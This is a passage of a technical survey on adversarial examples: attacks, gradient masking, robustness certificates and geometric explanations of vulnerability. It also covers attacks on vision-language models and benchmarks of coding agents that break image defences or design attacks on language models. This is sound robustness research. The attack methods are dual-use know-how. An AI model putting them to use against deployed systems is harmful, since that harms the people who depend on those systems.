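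Much of the attack's strength comes from using scores instead of confidences. When a network is nearly certain of the right answer, softmax is almost flat, so small changes to the image barely alter the confidences. For one objective built on the confidences, the average gradient was about a millionth at the original image and about a half at the nearest adversarial example, so no single value of c suits both. The scores changed almost linearly between the two images, with a correlation above 0.9, which fits the linear explanation.

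### Attacks without gradients and perturbations for many images

An attacker who can only send queries must estimate the gradient or do without it. Estimating one gradient by changing each input value in turn and measuring the effect on the output would take more than 150,000 queries for a photograph with 150,528 values. *Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last Hidden Layer Activations for Adversarial Robustness* (2022) describes several methods that need fewer queries. Square Attack uses no gradient. It tries random changes to square patches and keeps those that help. A bandit-based attack uses only the loss. It reduces the number of queries by assuming that the gradient resembles the one at the previous step and that neighbouring pixels have similar gradients. HopSkipJump needs only the final label. It finds a point on the decision boundary by binary search, estimates from nearby labels which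 way the boundary faces, and moves along it towards the original image.

A universal perturbation is one fixed pattern that fools a model on many different images. To build one, an attacker usually goes through a collection of images, extends the pattern whenever it fails on one, and trims it back to the budget each time. The attacker can then apply the pattern to new images without further computation. For the linear classifier of 3s and 7s, the FGSM pattern was already universal, apart from its sign. In a deep network, the gradient differs from image to image. The usual explanation for why a single pattern still works is that the decision boundaries near different images face in similar directions, and that those directions span only a few dimensions (summarised in Krishnamurthy Ramanaik, Callies and colleagues, 2026, *On Adversarial Vulnerability of Vision-Language Models*).

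### Why a failed attack proves nothing

In 2016, a defence called defensive distillation seemed to have nearly solved the problem, but only because existing attacks could not find the adversarial examples that remained. The defence trains one network, then trains a second on the first network's confidences instead of the plain labels, dividing the scores by a constant during training to make the confidences less extreme. It cut the success rate of existing attacks from 95% to 0.5%, but the Carlini–Wagner attacks later succeeded on 100% of the images tried.

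Multiplying all of a network's scores by 100 changes none of its answers, so it cannot make the network more robust, but it can make PGD fail. A lead of 2 for the correct class becomes a lead of 200, and the confidence in that class is then so close to 1 that a computer rounds it to exactly 1. The computed loss no longer changes with the input, so its gradient is zero and PGD has no direction to follow. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, found a similar problem in a published CIFAR-10 model, where almost every entry of the gradient was zero. Dividing the scores by a constant before the attack was enough to reveal a much lower robust accuracy.

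Researchers call this gradient masking: the model is still vulnerable, but its gradients no longer lead to the errors. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, described three ways in which a defence's design can cause it, and a way round each:

- **Shattered gradients.** The defence includes a step with no useful gradient, such as a filter that cleans the image before classification. The attacker runs the real step forwards but substitutes a smooth approximation when computing the gradient.
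- **Stochastic gradients.** The defence changes the input or the network at random, so one gradient says little about the next run. The attacker averages the gradient over many random draws.
- **Vanishing or exploding gradients.** The defence passes the image through a long loop of computation, and the gradient shrinks to nothing or grows without limit on the way back. The attacker rewrites the problem in other variables, which avoids the loop.

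Athalye and colleagues then examined nine defences accepted at ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference. All nine were meant to withstand an attacker with full knowledge of the model, but none came with a proof that it would. Seven relied on masked gradients. The new attacks broke six of these completely and one partially, within the budgets their designers had set. Robust accuracy fell to 0% for four of the six, and to 5% and 9% for the other two. The partially broken defence, tested on MNIST, kept 55%. The two defences without masked gradients used adversarial training. One of them, from Mądry and colleagues, kept 47% on CIFAR-10 with a budget of 0.031.

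Athalye and colleagues also listed five warning signs that an attack is failing because of masked gradients:

- A one-step attack works better than an attack with many steps.
- An attack that only sends queries works better than one that uses the weights.
- An attack with no limit on the size of the perturbation still fails on some images.
- Random sampling finds errors that the gradient attack misses.
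- A larger budget does not raise the success rate.

Each of the five signs is something that should not happen when an attack is working properly. For instance, an attacker with an unlimited budget could replace a picture of a dog with a picture of a cat, so the attack should always succeed. The absence of all five signs does not prove that a defence is sound, although other researchers began to treat it as proof. *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* (Popovic, Paudel and colleagues, 2022) showed that some defences that inject random noise mask their gradients without showing these signs.

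Croce and Hein tried to make testing less dependent on the tester's skill, noting that even papers that followed published guidelines had overestimated their robustness. They faulted ordinary PGD for its fixed step size and for its usual loss, which is sensitive to the scale of the scores. Their version, Auto-PGD, begins with a step of 2ε. At set checkpoints it halves the step if fewer than three quarters of recent moves raised the loss, or if the best result has stopped improving, and then continues from the best point so far. They also proposed a second loss, which divides the correct class's lead by the gap between the highest and third-highest scores, so that multiplying every score by 100 doesn't change it.

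The resulting test, AutoAttack, combines four attacks: Auto-PGD with the usual loss, Auto-PGD with the new loss, FAB, which looks for the smallest successful change, and Square Attack with 5,000 queries. An image counts as robust only if all four fail. Square Attack uses no gradients, so it can succeed where unhelpful gradients make the other three fail. Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on more than 50 classifiers from 35 papers. Robust accuracy was lower than reported in all but two cases, and more than 10 percentage points lower for 13 models.

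AutoAttack made results comparable, but it can't show that a model is safe, because that requires ruling out every attack. *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* points out that a model's AutoAttack score is only an upper bound on its true robust accuracy, since a stronger attack may exist.

### Proving that no perturbation works

Robust accuracy is at least the share of images with a proof of safety, or certificate, and at most the share that survive attack.

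Bound propagation produces a certificate by tracking ranges instead of single numbers. It gives each input value the range from xᵢ − ε to xᵢ + ε, then works out the range of every unit, layer by layer, up to the scores. If the lowest possible lead of the correct class is still positive, no attack within these input ranges can succeed.

A network with two inputs is enough to show both the method and its main weakness. Let both inputs be 0.5, and let the correct class's lead be

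lead = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) − 2·ReLU(x₁ − x₂)

With ε = 0.1, each input lies between 0.4 and 0.6. The sum x₁ + x₂ lies between 0.8 and 1.2. The difference x₁ − x₂ lies between −0.2 and 0.2, so its ReLU lies between 0 and 0.2. The lead is therefore at least 0.8 − 2 × 0.2 = 0.4, so the input is certified safe.

With ε = 0.2, the same calculation gives 0.6 − 2 × 0.4 = −0.2, so the proof fails. Yet the model is still safe, because its lowest possible lead is 0.2, at x₁ = 0.7 and x₂ = 0.3. The bound is too low because it uses the lowest x₁ for the sum and the highest x₁ for the difference, and x₁ can't be both at once. This error tends to grow from layer to layer. An exact method can avoid it by separately checking the cases where each ReLU is on or off, but 100 undecided units can produce up to 2¹⁰⁰ combinations, about 10³⁰. Simple range calculations take little more computation than running the network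 a couple of times, so the practical choice is between speed and a tight bound.

Randomized smoothing avoids looking inside the network. It builds a new classifier from the old one by adding Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ to the input many times and returning the most common answer. Suppose that under this noise the network gives the top answer with probability at least p_A and any other answer with probability at most p_B. The smoothed classifier's answer then cannot change within a Euclidean distance of

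R = (σ/2)·(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))

where Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the normal curve. The reason is that moving the input only shifts the cloud of noisy copies, and the old and new clouds largely overlap. The most damaging arrangement would be a flat boundary at right angles to the move, and the formula gives the distance at which even that arrangement produces a tie. With σ = 0.25, p_A = 0.9 and p_B = 0.1, the certified radius is 0.25 × 1.28 = 0.32.

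Smoothing works with a network of any size, but it guarantees safety only against small max-norm perturbations. On a CIFAR-10 image, which has 3,072 values, a Euclidean radius of 0.32 covers max-norm perturbations of up to 0.32/√3072, or about 1.5/255. Covering the standard 8/255 would take a radius of 1.74. More noise would extend the radius if the network stayed as accurate, but noise also obscures the object in the image.

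The method also takes a lot of computation, because p_A has to be estimated by running the network on many noisy copies of the input. If 100,000 copies all get the same label, a tester can be 99.9% sure that the radius is at least 3.8σ. A thousand times as many copies would raise this bound only to about 5.3σ. Because p_A is estimated, the certificate has a small chance of being wrong. It also applies only to the smoothed classifier, not the original network.

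In 2020, Croce and Hein judged that neither smoothing nor deterministic proofs could yet match the measured robustness of adversarial training on datasets like CIFAR-10 with large perturbations. Some of that gap is unavoidable, because a proof also has to cover attacks that nobody has invented yet.

### Language-model agents as testers

Breaking a new defence has usually required an expert to read its code and adapt an attack to it. Carlini, Rando and colleagues built AutoAdvExBench to measure whether language-model agents can do this. It contains 51 implementations of image defences from 46 research papers, and 24 simpler versions written for a self-study course. The agent receives the code and 1,000 images, and must return the images altered by no more than the allowed amount. A defence counts as broken if its accuracy on the altered images is less than half its accuracy on the originals.

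In the conference version, Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues (2025) reported that their strongest combination of agents broke 87% of the course exercises but only 37% of the defences from research papers. Success on the exercises also poorly predicted success on real code. Claude Sonnet 3.5 and Claude Opus 4 broke similar shares of the exercises (75% and 79%), but Sonnet 3.5 broke 13% of the real defences and Opus 4 broke 30%.

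The first version of the benchmark recorded where the agents got stuck by splitting the job into four stages: run the defended model, make it differentiable, try FGSM, and extend that to an attack with many steps. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best agent on real defences at that time, completed these stages for 31, 22, 13 and 11 of the 51 defences. It therefore failed on 20 defences before computing any gradients. No agent broke any of the 16 defences written for an old version of the TensorFlow library, because the agents kept calling functions that the old version lacks. Masked gradients stopped some of the later attempts, but much of the difficulty was ordinary software engineering.

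Agents have become much better at software engineering since mid-2025, so the 37% figure probably understates what they can do now. A later result on a different task supports this. *Claudini* (2026) found that coding agents, given a library of existing attacks on language models and a way to score new ones, designed algorithms that outperformed more than 30 earlier methods.

### Vision-language models, depth estimation and text

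The four-part procedure also works for models that do not return a label, though each part may need a new definition. Vision-language models answer questions about pictures in free text, so a test has to measure how much the answer changes. Krishnamurthy Ramanaik and colleagues compared three such models' descriptions of 100 ImageNet pictures before and after an attack. The models were Gemma-3, Qwen2.5-VL and LLaVA-1.5, with 4 to 7 billion weights each. The attack used the models' weights and took 1,000 gradient steps per image. It pushed the models' internal representations away from their original values and towards directions that certain layers nearly erase.

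With max-norm budgets between 0.002 and 0.005, this attack changed the descriptions more than six others did. On Qwen2.5-VL, a measure of similarity in meaning was 8% to 20% lower than under the best rival attack, but on Gemma-3 it was less than 1% lower. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, these budgets are roughly half a step to just over one step on an 8-bit scale. Saving the picture as an ordinary image file could therefore remove part of the perturbation, so the experiment is better evidence of the models' sensitivity than of a practical threat.

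Changes large enough for people to see can also reveal weaknesses, as work on stereo cameras shows. These cameras estimate distance by finding the same point in two pictures taken side by side and measuring how far it has shifted. Evenly spaced stripes create several equally good matches, and a wrong match gives a wrong distance. According to the University of Florida's *Simple visual patterns can trick AI-powered vehicles and robots, UF research finds* (2026), researchers projected a checkerboard-like pattern onto the back of a vehicle. An autonomous vehicle's perception system then underestimated the distance to part of that vehicle by enough to trigger automatic braking. Although the pattern was visible, it did not change the true distance, so the system had made an error.

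The team found the same fault in conventional algorithms and AI models, and noted that fences and other regular objects can cause it without an attacker. The weakness therefore comes at least partly from how stereo vision matches points, and the researchers changed the matching instead of only training on more examples.

Text changes the search more fundamentally because words, unlike pixel values, can't be changed by arbitrarily small amounts. A gradient can suggest which words matter, but following it leads to points in the model's embedding space that correspond to no word, so the search has to swap whole words or word fragments and test the result. With a vocabulary of 50,000, a 20-word message has about a million one-word substitutions, which a tester could check exhaustively, but nearly 500 billion two-word substitutions. It is also harder to ensure that the true label stays the same,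 since a single "not" can reverse a sentence's meaning and no simple norm measures how much the meaning has changed.

These difficulties have slowed the testing of language models. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) notes that gradient methods that need little computation, such as PGD, break image defences far more effectively than people can. But researchers often test defences for language models only against fixed or weak attacks. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) describes a move from hand-written attacks on text models to automated search, and still calls adversarial examples an unsolved problem.

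## The boundary explanation: decision boundaries that lie close to the data

Attacks such as DeepFool measure how far an image is from the decision boundary, but they do not explain why that distance is so short. Tanay and Griffin attributed the short distance to a boundary that runs almost alongside the data manifold. This manifold has far fewer dimensions than the input space. *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* estimated that the images in one CIFAR-10 class vary in only about 20 independent ways, although each image has 3,072 values. Test accuracy depends only on how the boundary divides the manifold, so the boundary can run in any direction outside it.

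Even a flat boundary can lie close to the data, so the boundary explanation does not need strong nonlinearity. But linearity alone is not enough to produce adversarial examples, since Tanay and Griffin constructed image classes on which a linear classifier has none.

### A tilted boundary in two dimensions

Suppose each input has two values, but natural inputs vary only in the first, and the second is always 0. One class has its centre at (1, 0) and the other at (−1, 0). The obvious boundary is the line through the origin at right angles to the first axis. Tilting that line by an angle θ gives the classifier

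score = x₁·cos θ + x₂·sin θ

where the sign of the score decides the class. For natural inputs x₂ is 0, so the score is x₁·cos θ, which has the same sign as x₁ at any tilt below 90°. Every label therefore stays correct. But the weights (cos θ, sin θ) have length 1, so the size of the score is also the distance to the boundary. For the point (1, 0), that distance is cos θ.

| Tilt | Distance from (1, 0) to the boundary | Nearest boundary point |
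|---|---|---|
| 0° | 1 | (0, 0) |
| 45° | 0.71 | (0.5, −0.5) |
| 80° | 0.17 | (0.97, −0.17) |
| 89° | 0.017 | (0.9997, −0.017) |

At 89°, the shortest perturbation is almost entirely along the second axis. Natural inputs never vary along that axis, so no test set of natural inputs could reveal the tilt.

Real data usually vary at least a little in most directions, so tilting the boundary changes some labels. Tanay and Griffin calculated how many for a bell-shaped cloud of points centred on the boundary, with a standard deviation of 1 along the first axis and 0.001 along the second. Increasing the tilt from 9° to 81° changes the labels of only 0.2% of the points, but it reduces the distance from the boundary to any point on the first axis to less than a sixth of what it was.

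### Deviation angle and adversarial strength

Tanay and Griffin measured tilt in real classifiers by using the boundary of the nearest-centroid classifier as the untilted reference. This classifier averages the training images of each class and assigns a new image to the class with the closer average. Its weight vector points from one average to the other. The deviation angle is the angle between this vector and the weight vector of the linear classifier under study. In the example above, it is θ.

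They also defined adversarial strength, using reflections. Let i and j be the average images of the two classes, and let m be the reflection of i through the boundary, as in a mirror. If a classifier of 3s and 7s had no adversarial examples, reflecting a 3 would produce a genuine 7. The strength is

arctan(‖j − m‖ / ‖i − m‖)

The strength is 0° when the reflection of one average lands on the other, and approaches 90° when the reflection lies close to the original. In the example, the two distances are 2·sin θ and 2·cos θ, so the strength is again θ. Tanay and Griffin proved that strength equals the deviation angle whenever the boundary passes midway between the averages.

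### Overfitting and regularisation

Tanay and Griffin suggested that overfitting causes the boundary to tilt. Most training sets contain a few images that a sensible boundary misclassifies. Accidental differences in low-variance directions may be enough to separate these images, but only if the classifier puts large weights on those directions, which tilts the boundary. Regularisation discourages such large weights.

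They tested the idea with support vector machines (SVMs), linear classifiers that separate two classes by the widest possible gap. In one test, they replaced 5% of the images in an artificial dataset with random noise, so any classifier's expected error rate on new images was at least 2.5%. With regularisation, the SVM misclassified 2.2% of the training images and had a deviation angle of about 3°. Without regularisation, it classified every training image correctly, including the noise, and the angle was 87°. The perturbations that fooled the unregularised SVM were barely visible and looked like noise, much like those for GoogLeNet, even though the SVM was linear.

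Tanay and Griffin tried seven levels of regularisation on MNIST 3s and 7s. The deviation angle rose from 4° at the strongest level to 83° at the weakest. A boundary midway between the two class averages would be about eight times closer to them at 83° than at 4°. Test error was lowest at an intermediate level. With weaker regularisation, training error approached zero while test error rose, and the weights shifted towards directions in which the digits vary little. The weights never had a component along directions in which the training digits did not vary at all, because those directions cannot help separate them.

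Another of their experiments complicates the link with overfitting. They rescaled every pixel to the same variability, a common preprocessing step that magnifies pixels near the edge of the image that hardly ever change. With regularisation tuned for accuracy, the SVM's test error then improved slightly to 1.2%, but its deviation angle was about 86°. A classifier can therefore tilt sharply and still do well on new digits. Tanay and Griffin concluded that this kind of regularisation prevents tilting only when it acts directly on pixel values, which it does not do in the inner layers of a deep network.

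### The unused dimensions around the data

In *On the Geometry of Adversarial Examples*, Khoury and Hadfield-Menell (2018) extended the idea to curved data. They focused on codimension, the number of input dimensions minus the dimension of the data manifold. CIFAR-10 images have 3,072 input dimensions, so a class that forms a 20-dimensional manifold has a codimension of 3,052. To withstand every perturbation of size up to ε, a classifier must be correct throughout a tube of radius ε around the manifold. The tube extends into every input dimension, but the training images provide almost no information about most of it.

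In their main experiment, Khoury and Hadfield-Menell used two concentric circles, with radii of 1 and 3, as the classes. They added more and more input values that were always zero, which left the gap between the circles unchanged. They limited the Euclidean length of perturbations, so the extra inputs did not allow larger perturbations. The networks still became steadily less robust. A nearest-neighbour classifier, which copies the label of the closest training point, classified the same perturbed inputs almost perfectly. Unused dimensions therefore reduce robustness only if the boundary leans towards the data as it extends into them.

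They also found that about 90% of FGSM perturbations were within 10° of perpendicular to the circle. This is weak evidence of tilting, because one perpendicular direction leads straight to the other circle, and with 501 inputs almost any random direction is also close to perpendicular.

*Effect of Ambient-Intrinsic Dimension Gap on Adversarial Vulnerability* (2024) later argued that off-manifold attacks are a fundamental consequence of this gap in dimension, and that needlessly high image resolution makes models more vulnerable. Tanay and Griffin had found no such effect when they enlarged MNIST digits.

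### The dimpled manifold model

Shamir, Melamed and BenShmuel (2021), in *The Dimpled Manifold Model of Adversarial Examples in Machine Learning*, proposed that ordinary training brings the boundary close to the data, with or without overfitting. Picture the data as a flat sheet floating in a room, with clusters of two classes scattered across it. Vertical walls could separate the clusters, but according to the model, training does something else:

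1. **Clinging.** The boundary starts in a random position. Corrections for misclassified examples quickly pull it towards the sheet until it lies close to the whole surface.
2. **Dimpling.** The boundary then slowly develops shallow dimples, so that it passes below the clusters of one class and above those of the other.

Shallow dimples are enough if the network's score changes steeply in the vertical direction. An attacker can then cross the boundary by moving an image slightly up or down, instead of across the sheet to another cluster. This would explain why perturbations are so small and why they don't resemble the target class.

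Small networks trained on points along a line or plane went through both phases. For a large network trained on CIFAR-10, the average distance from test images to the boundary fell in the first few passes through the data and then fluctuated. But the distance was already small before training, so this only modestly supports a clinging phase.

Shamir and colleagues also compared attacks on and off the manifold. They approximated the manifold near each image with an autoencoder, a network that compresses images into a short code and reconstructs them. They restricted PGD to directions either along the manifold or perpendicular to it. The table gives the average distance to an adversarial example as a multiple of the distance for unrestricted PGD. The last column gives the multiple expected along the manifold if the boundary were flat and faced a random direction. This multiple is the square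 root of the ratio of input dimensions to manifold dimensions.

| Dataset | Off the manifold | Along the manifold | Along the manifold, random boundary |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1.03 | 3.6 | 7.0 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1.01 | 6.2 | 4.9 |
| ImageNet | 1.02 | 5.7 | 6.5 |

Attacks restricted to directions off the manifold had to go barely further than unrestricted attacks, while those restricted to directions along it had to go several times further. In the two-dimensional example, a distance about 6 times as long corresponds to a tilt of 80°. Unlike the attacks off the manifold, those along it made recognisable changes, such as reshaping an aeroplane's wings to look like a bird's.

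However, a boundary facing a random direction would give similar multiples, because most directions leave the manifold. The experiment therefore supports the claim that off-manifold directions make images easy to attack, but not the claim that training favours those directions.

### Adversarial examples on the manifold

Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2018), in *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization*, found that some adversarial examples are on the manifold. If all of them were off it, a classifier could be perfect on natural images and still be vulnerable. To know exactly where the manifold was, they created FONTS, a dataset of the letters A to J in 1,000 typefaces. A program draws each image using a short list of settings, such as rotation and size. Their attack followed the gradient with respect to these settings instead of the pixels, so every altered image was still a letter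 the program could draw. For handwriting, clothing and faces, they trained generative networks to approximate the manifold of each class.

The attack found legible letters that the classifier mislabelled, although they were much harder to find than ordinary adversarial examples. When ordinary PGD perturbed a letter, the closest point on the manifold was nearly always the original letter, so the perturbation was almost at right angles to the manifold. Boundary tilting can explain these ordinary examples but not the ones on the manifold.

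Stutz and colleagues argued that on-manifold examples are just generalisation errors, the kind of mistake that a test set measures. As they increased the number of training images from 250 to 40,000, test error and the success of on-manifold attacks fell together, while the success of ordinary attacks barely changed. The evidence is clearest for FONTS, because the generative networks used for the other datasets sometimes produced malformed letters or unrealistic faces, which are not on the manifold.

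Gilmer and colleagues had found on-manifold adversarial examples for two concentric spheres. Khoury and Hadfield-Menell gave a similar reply to this finding: they pointed out that the training points covered the spheres too thinly. On their own densely sampled data, adversarial examples existed even when the network classified the whole manifold correctly.

The results of Stutz and colleagues also count against overfitting as the cause of ordinary adversarial examples. If overfitting were the cause, more training data should have made these examples rarer, but it did not. Their perturbation budget of 0.3 was large enough that attacks might have succeeded regardless of the training set, but they also measured the average perturbation size on the face images and reached the same conclusion.

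### From linear classifiers to deep networks

Tanay and Griffin proved their results only for linear classifiers and offered a nonlinear version of tilting as a hypothesis about deep networks. *A New Angle on L2 Regularization* (2018) extended the analysis to a two-layer network and noted that when the boundary isn't flat, no single angle determines how close it is to every image.

Melamed, Yehudai and Vardi (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Exist in Two-Layer ReLU Networks for Low Dimensional Linear Subspaces*, proved that a similar effect occurs in a simple network, for a different reason:

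1. The first layer's weights start as random numbers.
2. Each training step adds multiples of the training inputs to those weights.
3. If all the inputs lie in a flat subspace, the part of the weights perpendicular to it never changes.
4. That leftover part has no effect on natural inputs, but it responds to any perturbation that leaves the subspace.

An SVM puts no weight on directions in which the data do not vary, but a network starts with random weights there and keeps them through training, even without overfitting. Melamed and colleagues proved that, given enough of these unused dimensions, a small perturbation in one fixed direction can flip the label of any natural input. The size needed depends on the network's score for that input. For a network with 100 hidden units and 224 by 224 colour photographs, the proof requires about 67,000 unused dimensions.

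If leftover weights are the cause, shrinking them should make the network harder to fool. Melamed and colleagues proved that smaller starting weights or regularisation reduce the gradient perpendicular to the data. They also trained a three-layer network on MNIST digits compressed to 32 dimensions. Smaller starting weights in the first layer moved the boundary further away in directions off the data subspace, but made almost no difference within it. This is stronger evidence of a cause than measuring the angles of perturbations, because they changed the suspected cause and observed the result. The theorem covers only two-layer networks with a fixed second layer, and Melamed and colleagues left curved manifolds as an open problem.

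Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues (2026), in *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries*, measured boundaries in full-size networks trained on CIFAR-10. For each of 100 test images, they found the closest boundary point they could, then the closest in a direction perpendicular to the first, and so on for 50 directions. The distance grew slowly, and for ordinarily trained networks even the 50th perturbation was hard to see. The boundary was usually also close in directions between these 50.

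Flat boundaries could not produce this pattern. With ten classes, an image has boundaries with nine other classes, and each step of the search would eliminate at least one of them, leaving none after nine steps. The boundaries of deep networks must therefore bend around an image, so a single tilted plane is too simple a model. The search also did not separate directions that leave the data manifold from those that stay on it, so it confirms that boundaries are close but does not show that tilting is the reason.

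Paiton and colleagues found that adversarial training moved the boundaries further from the data and made them flatter. The greater distance fits a conjecture in *Bridging Adversarial Robustness and Gradient Interpretability* (2019) that adversarial training removes the boundary's tilt along low-variance directions. The flattening is harder to reconcile with the dimpled manifold model, because Shamir and colleagues expected adversarial training to deepen the dimples and make the boundary turn more sharply.

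## The high-dimension explanations: the geometry of input space and of class regions

Two easily confused explanations attribute adversarial examples to high dimension. The inevitability theorems show that in many high-dimensional input spaces, most points lie close to any large set, so every classifier is vulnerable. The class-region view concerns trained networks, which confidently assign far too much of the input space to each class. Better training could change these class regions but not the geometry of the input space.

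### Concentration of measure

Like random noise, a random point on a sphere in a high number of dimensions, n, has only about 1/√n of its length in any given direction. On a sphere of radius 1 in 500 dimensions, that is about 0.045. Nearly every point on the sphere therefore lies close to the equator, whichever direction is chosen as north.

If we expand the southern half of the sphere to include every point within 0.1 of it, the expanded region covers 55% of the surface on an ordinary globe and about 99% in 500 dimensions.

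The starting set can be any half of the sphere. An isoperimetric inequality, a theorem about which shapes have the smallest borders, shows that a hemisphere grows more slowly when expanded outward than any other set covering half the sphere. Any such set, however scattered, therefore comes within 0.1 of about 99% of all points. This effect, called concentration of measure, also occurs in cubes and in Gaussian (bell-shaped) clouds of points. If the large set consists of inputs that a classifier labels wrongly, most other inputs have an error nearby.

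### Concentric spheres

Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018), in *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, tested this idea on data whose geometry they knew exactly. Their two classes were spheres in 500 dimensions, with radii of 1 and 1.3. A ReLU network trained on 50 million points made no errors on 20 million new ones. Yet a version of PGD restricted to the sphere found errors at an average distance of 0.18 from points on the inner sphere, while the closest two of 10,000 random points on that sphere were 1.25 apart.

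They proved that the average distance to the nearest error on the inner sphere can be at most about

Φ⁻¹(1 − error rate) / √n

where Φ⁻¹ is the same normal-curve function as in randomized smoothing. The errors are furthest from other points when they form a single round cap at one pole, but even a small cap reaches almost to the equator. With an error rate of 1%, the limit is 0.10. Cutting the error rate to one in ten million raises it only to 0.23. Gilmer and colleagues trained networks of three designs, the largest with 29 million weights, and found distances close to this limit whenever they could measure the error rate. On this data, the networks were vulnerable because they made any errors at all, not because the errors were in unusually bad places.

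A simpler network showed how errors can be so rare and yet so close. Its decision boundary was an ellipsoid,

a₁z₁² + a₂z₂² + … + a₅₀₀z₅₀₀² = 1

where the z values are the input's coordinates after a rotation. The network is perfect only if every coefficient lies between 0.59 and 1. After training on a million points, most of the coefficients were outside this range, but the network still made no errors on 20 million samples. A random point has small coordinates in every direction, so the wrong coefficients average out. An attacker can instead move the point towards an axis with a bad coefficient.

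With unlimited training data, all 500 coefficients were correct and the adversarial examples disappeared. A classifier can therefore avoid errors on the spheres despite their high dimension. A rule that classified each input by its length would make no errors and would withstand any perturbation shorter than 0.15. *A Spectral View of Adversarially Robust Features* (2018) also described a nearly perfect robust classifier for this data, based on the distances between points.

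Gilmer and colleagues found a much looser connection between error rate and distance to the nearest error on MNIST. They constructed a hypothetical set of errors that contained 1% of the digits but was, on average, 6.59 away from a digit. For a real convolutional network with an error rate of 0.7%, the average distance was only 1.3. Errors could have been about five times as far away, so geometry alone doesn't explain why they were so close.

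### From a few errors to errors near most inputs

*The Curse of Concentration in Robust Learning* (Mahloujifar, Diochnos and Mahmoody, 2018) extended the argument from spheres to any space with concentration of measure. Its definition of an adversarial example requires the prediction to be wrong for the altered input, so the result applies only to classifiers that already make some errors.

Let α(b) be the largest share of inputs that can lie further than b from a set containing at least half of all inputs. Suppose the error rate is greater than α(b₁). The proof has two steps:

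1. Imagine that at least half of all inputs were further than b₁ from every error. All but a share α(b₁) of inputs would lie within b₁ of that half. The errors make up more than α(b₁), so at least one would lie within b₁ of that half, which is a contradiction. More than half of all inputs must therefore lie within b₁ of an error.
2. Those inputs now form a set containing more than half of the total. All but a share α(b₂) of inputs lie within b₂ of this set, and so within b₁ + b₂ of an error.

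Images with independent pixels are one case where α falls quickly. If a classifier gets 1% of such images wrong, and each image has 784 pixels, changing 85 pixels (11%) is enough to make it misclassify 99% of them. For images with 150,528 values, changing about 1,180 values (0.8%) is enough. But neighbouring pixels in a photograph are far from independent, and Mahloujifar and colleagues left open whether real images have this kind of concentration.

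### A bound that covers perfect classifiers

Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Are adversarial examples inevitable?*, removed the need for existing errors by comparing the new prediction with the original image's label. Their images fill a cube in which every value runs from 0 to 1. Consider any class to which the classifier assigns at most half of the cube. The probability that a random image from the class is either misclassified or has an adversarial example within Euclidean distance ε is at least

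1 − U·exp(−πε²)/(2πε)

Here U is the peak density of the class, measured against an even spread over the cube. A class that fills the whole cube evenly has U = 1, the smallest possible value. One that evenly fills a fraction v of the cube has U = 1/v. (The published theorem has 2π in the exponent, which Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues corrected to π using its proof.)

The reasoning is similar to that for the sphere. Inputs outside the class's region fill at least half of the cube, so all but a fraction exp(−πε²)/(2πε) of the cube lies within ε of them. Only the remaining points are safe. Since the density of the class never exceeds U, at most U times that fraction of its images are safe.

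With U = 1 and ε = 1, the bound is 99.3%. A perturbation of length 1, spread evenly over a photograph with 150,528 values, changes each value by 0.0026, which is less than one step on an 8-bit scale. If natural classes filled the cube evenly, no classifier could be robust.

However, modest structure in the data makes U enormous. Suppose each of the 150,528 values in a class can vary over only half of its range. The class then fills 1/2¹⁵⁰⁵²⁸ of the cube, so U is 2¹⁵⁰⁵²⁸. The bound is negative, and so guarantees nothing, until ε reaches about 182, which is almost the length of a typical photograph as a vector.

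The bound is also weak for the max norm. At the standard CIFAR-10 budget of 8/255, it is negative even when U = 1.

If a class lies exactly on a low-dimensional manifold, it has no volume and U is infinite. Shafahi and colleagues suggested adding random noise to each image to give the class some volume, but if the noise is faint, the volume is tiny and U is still huge. They concluded that the question of whether adversarial examples are inevitable is "ill-posed", because the answer depends on the data, the attacker's strength and the measure of distance.

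### Classes that occupy a tiny volume

People recognise natural images despite small perturbations, so at least one robust classifier seems to exist. In *Adversarial Examples Might be Avoidable*, Pal, Sulam and Vidal (2023) proved that a robust classifier can exist only if at least one class has nearly all its probability in a set whose volume shrinks exponentially with the number of dimensions. This property is called localisation here, to avoid confusion with concentration of measure.

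A robust classifier needs a margin around the images it protects, and in high dimensions that margin takes up nearly all of a region's volume. If the region were a 3,072-dimensional ball, for example, a margin of 10% of the radius would leave about 1/10¹⁴⁰ of the volume for the protected images.

Localisation alone does not guarantee that a robust classifier exists, because two classes could occupy the same tiny region. Pal and colleagues proved that robustness is possible if the classes are also well separated, with very little of any class lying within 2ε of the regions where the others are localised. A classifier can then give each region's label to everything within ε of it. In one of their examples, the first class occupies a small cap on a sphere, with its density rising to infinity at the centre, and the second class covers the rest. The infinite density makes the inevitability bound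 uninformative, and a flat boundary separates the classes robustly. The proof establishes that a robust classifier exists but does not provide a general way to find one.

Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues tested whether real images are localised. They used photographs of vegetable seeds and food, and pictures made by ten image generators. For each class, they fitted a box around the images, aligned with the directions in which the images varied most, and calculated

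λ = −ln(volume of the box) / n

If λ is positive and does not shrink as n grows, the volume falls at least exponentially. For the seeds, the average λ rose from 0.80 at 32 by 32 pixels to 2.91 at 96 by 96, which means the geometric mean of the box's side lengths fell from 0.45 to 0.05. The average λ also rose in the other two collections, from 0.82 to 2.27 and from 1.28 to 2.70.

Since U is at least 1 divided by the volume of the box, the inevitability bound can be informative only if the mean squared change per value is greater than about λ/π. Even at λ = 0.80, this requires changing a typical value by half of its full range. The attacks in the same study typically needed changes of 0.01 or less, so the bound is uninformative for changes that small.

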